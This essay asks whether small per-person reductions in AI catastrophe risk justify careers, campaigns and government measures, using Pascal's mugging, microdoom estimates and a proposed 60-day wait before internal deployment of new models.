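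People usually still act when the odds are around one in a million. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fatal crashes caused by an engine failure are rarer than one in a million flights, yet pilots practice for engine failures and plan for one before takeoff. Any single practice session reduces the risk of a fatal crash by much less than one in a million. Many people also vote to influence the result of an election, even though one vote among 50 million has between a one in 50 million and a one in 5 million chance of deciding it, depending on how close the race is.

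The size of a probability also depends on how people divide up an action. Crossing a road once without looking might carry an 8 in a million chance of serious injury. For someone who did it every day for 50 years, the chance would be about 14%. If people followed a rule of ignoring chances below one in 100,000, they could justify each crossing, and therefore the whole dangerous habit.

Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that it is hard to find a rule that rejects efforts to protect the distant future without also rejecting seatbelts, voting or safer nuclear reactors. But he calls it naive to say that preventing extinction should come before everything else even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

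The comparisons to voting and air safety are a good answer to the objection that one person's chance of changing the outcome is too small to act on. They are a weaker answer to the objection that estimates of this chance are groundless, because people know how votes decide elections and have long records of air accidents. Defenders of AI risk arguments also compare AI safety to cancer research, where one scientist is unlikely to make a breakthrough. But cancer researchers as a group make useful discoveries every year, so a newcomer can estimate the odds from their record. A newcomer to AI safety can't do the same, because nobody can yet count the catastrophes that safety researchers have prevented.

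### What one career might achieve

A few people have tried to put a number on it anyway. In an early calculation on an online forum, the writer supposed a 10% chance of superintelligence within 100 years and a 30% chance that people could solve the safety problem by working harder and earlier. A team of five would raise the odds of a solution by a hundredth of that 30%, or 0.3 percentage points:

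0.10 × 0.003 / 5 = 0.00006

or 60 in a million for each person. At the time, five people would have increased the whole field's effort by a fifth.

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a 2023 post by Nikola Jurkovic, reaches a similar figure with a simple model, which assumes that a field of 100,000 people would lower the risk by 20 percentage points and that each newcomer adds less than the one before. One more career then lowers the risk by 49 in a million if the field already has 350 people, and by about 5 in a million if it has 3,500. A second version assumes that the 350 people have already lowered the risk by 10 percentage points, and that a tenth of them account for 90% of the effect. The average person then lowers the risk by 286 in a million, and the median person by 31 in a million. A third version, in which the effect grows steadily with the number of people, gives 10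 in a million.

Jurkovic calls the models extremely naive. The average of 286 is 10 percentage points divided by 350, so it can't be more reliable than the assumption that the field has already had that much effect. The models can show what follows from a belief about the whole field, but they aren't evidence for that belief.

One forum commenter accepted a figure of about 50 in a million, or one in 20,000, and still found it Pascalian. The commenter wouldn't devote a life to a religion for that chance of infinite bliss, so wouldn't devote a career to AI safety either. Another replied that nobody objects to a lottery with one in 20,000 odds if the prize is large enough to make the ticket a good buy. The first commenter answered that how much a person gives up also matters, and that voting is different because it takes so little of a person's life. That is a reasonable way to decide about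 a career, and people avoid risky start-ups for similar reasons. But it concerns how much to stake on long odds, and 50 in a million is still 50 times Borel's cutoff for chances that people can ignore.

### Efforts that add up

Gowers's figure of over eight million lives applies collectively to the mathematicians at the institute he advises, which Jacob Tsimerman founded. The figure is 0.1% of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive now, so it doesn't depend on an enormous future population. It does depend on the risk falling by 0.1 percentage points. A relative cut of 0.1%, from 10% to 9.99%, would save about 820,000 lives in expectation.

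At Jurkovic's figure of 49 in a million per career, a change of 0.1 percentage points would take about 20 careers, which doesn't sound like too many for an institute. But Gowers doesn't estimate how likely the mathematicians are to achieve it. They would have to find a better theory of safe AI, and developers would have to use it in time. According to Gowers, Tsimerman readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more, especially in the short term.

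Many small reductions in risk can add up to a large one. If 10,000 people each lower the risk by 1 in 100,000, and their effects add, the total reduction is 10 percentage points. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, rejects the argument that people can ignore extinction risks because no individual is likely to make a difference.

A single vote is unlikely to change an election because many people vote, but their votes together decide the result. In Pascal's mugging, handing over a wallet is unlikely to change anything because the stranger probably doesn't have the claimed power. The stranger is no more likely to have it if 10,000 people hand over their wallets. Both problems can arise in AI safety. One researcher's work may be a small part of what thousands achieve together, and if the field's main methods don't work on very capable systems, all of them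 will fail. An estimate of one career's effect should therefore state separately how likely the methods are to work at all.

### Efforts that make things worse

Safety work can also raise the risk, as a commenter pointed out to Thornley, who agreed that people should take this into account:

reduction in risk = P(the action prevents catastrophe) − P(the action causes it)

Suppose a project has a 60 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 50 in a million chance of causing one. It has a 110 in a million chance of changing the outcome, but it lowers the risk by only 10 in a million. If the two chances were reversed, it would raise the risk by the same amount.

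*Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?* suggests treating an argument as a mugging if it seems to support the opposite action equally well. For example, an unseen rival might reward Pascal for refusing the mugger. This test is harder to apply to the argument for founding Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the company set out to lower overall risk by developing AI carefully and encouraging competitors to copy its safety practices. He thinks this works better if Anthropic is in the lead, but concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Someone equally worried about AI could use that concession to argue against founding such a company.

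Evidence could favor one side here, as it can't with the unseen rival. Researchers could study which safety practices other companies adopted because of Anthropic, and how much sooner powerful systems arrived because of it. Amodei reports that competitors became more interested in a practice after recruits told them it was why they had chosen Anthropic. His report is relevant, but he has an obvious interest in the answer, and the report covers only the benefit.

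### When a government acts

Another reply to Thornley was that people who cite a high risk are often discussing what a country should do. A government can regulate every AI company within its borders, so if the risk is high, the government can probably do something substantial about it. Thornley accepted this, but said that a high risk doesn't imply that one person can reduce it.

Shulman and Thornley make a case of this kind for the United States in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They propose measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They estimate that these measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000.

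With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The measures would therefore save about 180,000 of 330 million American lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for a life is $7 million, which makes those lives worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted by 7% a year for ten years, that is $646 billion, well above the cost.

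The argument gives no weight to future generations or to people in other countries, so it doesn't rely on astronomical stakes, but it does rely on the 0.1 percentage point figure. The measures would break even at about 0.06 percentage points, and at 0.01 they would cost six times what they were worth. Shulman and Thornley call 0.1 a low bar and think 0.5 is a better estimate, but they admit that a full defense would take more space than they had. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the budget, and most of the rest would go to pandemics, so the 0.1 is not an estimate of what a government could do about AI alone.

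### From a waiting period to a lower risk

In November 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop the next ones. Suppose a campaigner wants Congress to require a 60-day wait. For the campaign to prevent a catastrophe, seven things have to happen:

1. The law passes, and wouldn't have passed without the campaigner.
2. It takes effect before AI systems become too powerful to control.
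3. Companies obey it.
4. The wait slows AI progress.
5. Researchers use the extra time to find and fix a fault that they would otherwise have missed.
6. The fault would have led to catastrophe, and nothing else would have stopped it.
7. No developer outside the law causes a catastrophe instead.

The campaign could fail early because of timing. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks superintelligence could arrive around early 2028 if nothing slows it down. He argues that most people doing nontechnical safety work are following plans unlikely to produce results within the next 6 to 12 months, when he thinks they will need to. There is at least a detailed proposal for compliance. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), annawang suggests that developers send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model, then use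 that version only for safety testing until the waiting period ends.

Researchers have modeled the fourth step. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and that the 14-day wait Anthropic is trying would delay it by 37 days if companies kept to it. The effect is modest because companies would continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both results come from the AI Futures Project's modeling, so their rough agreement only weakly confirms them.

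The fifth step has much less support. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slower progress would give risk prevention time to keep up, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Four months is much less than that. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. Annawang also warns that some faults, such as those that emerge only when many agents work together, take longer to appear in more capable models.

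Some invented numbers show how the campaigner's position differs from that of Congress. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the law takes effect in time and companies obey it. If they do, there is a 1% chance that the delay prevents a catastrophe and a 0.4% chance that it causes one, perhaps by letting a less careful foreign developer take the lead:

0.5 × (0.01 − 0.004) = 0.003

If Congress passes the law, the risk falls by 0.3 percentage points. A campaigner with a one in 1,000 chance of deciding whether it passes lowers the risk by 3 in a million. Both figures depend on the 1% and the 0.4%, and there is hardly any evidence for either. If the 0.4% were 1.2% instead, the law would raise the risk.

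Anthropic's trial of the 14-day wait could provide some of that evidence. Testers could keep examining each model for 60 days and record any serious faults they found only after the first two weeks. If they regularly found such faults, the case for a longer wait would be stronger, but if they found none in several models, supporters of the law should lower the 1%.
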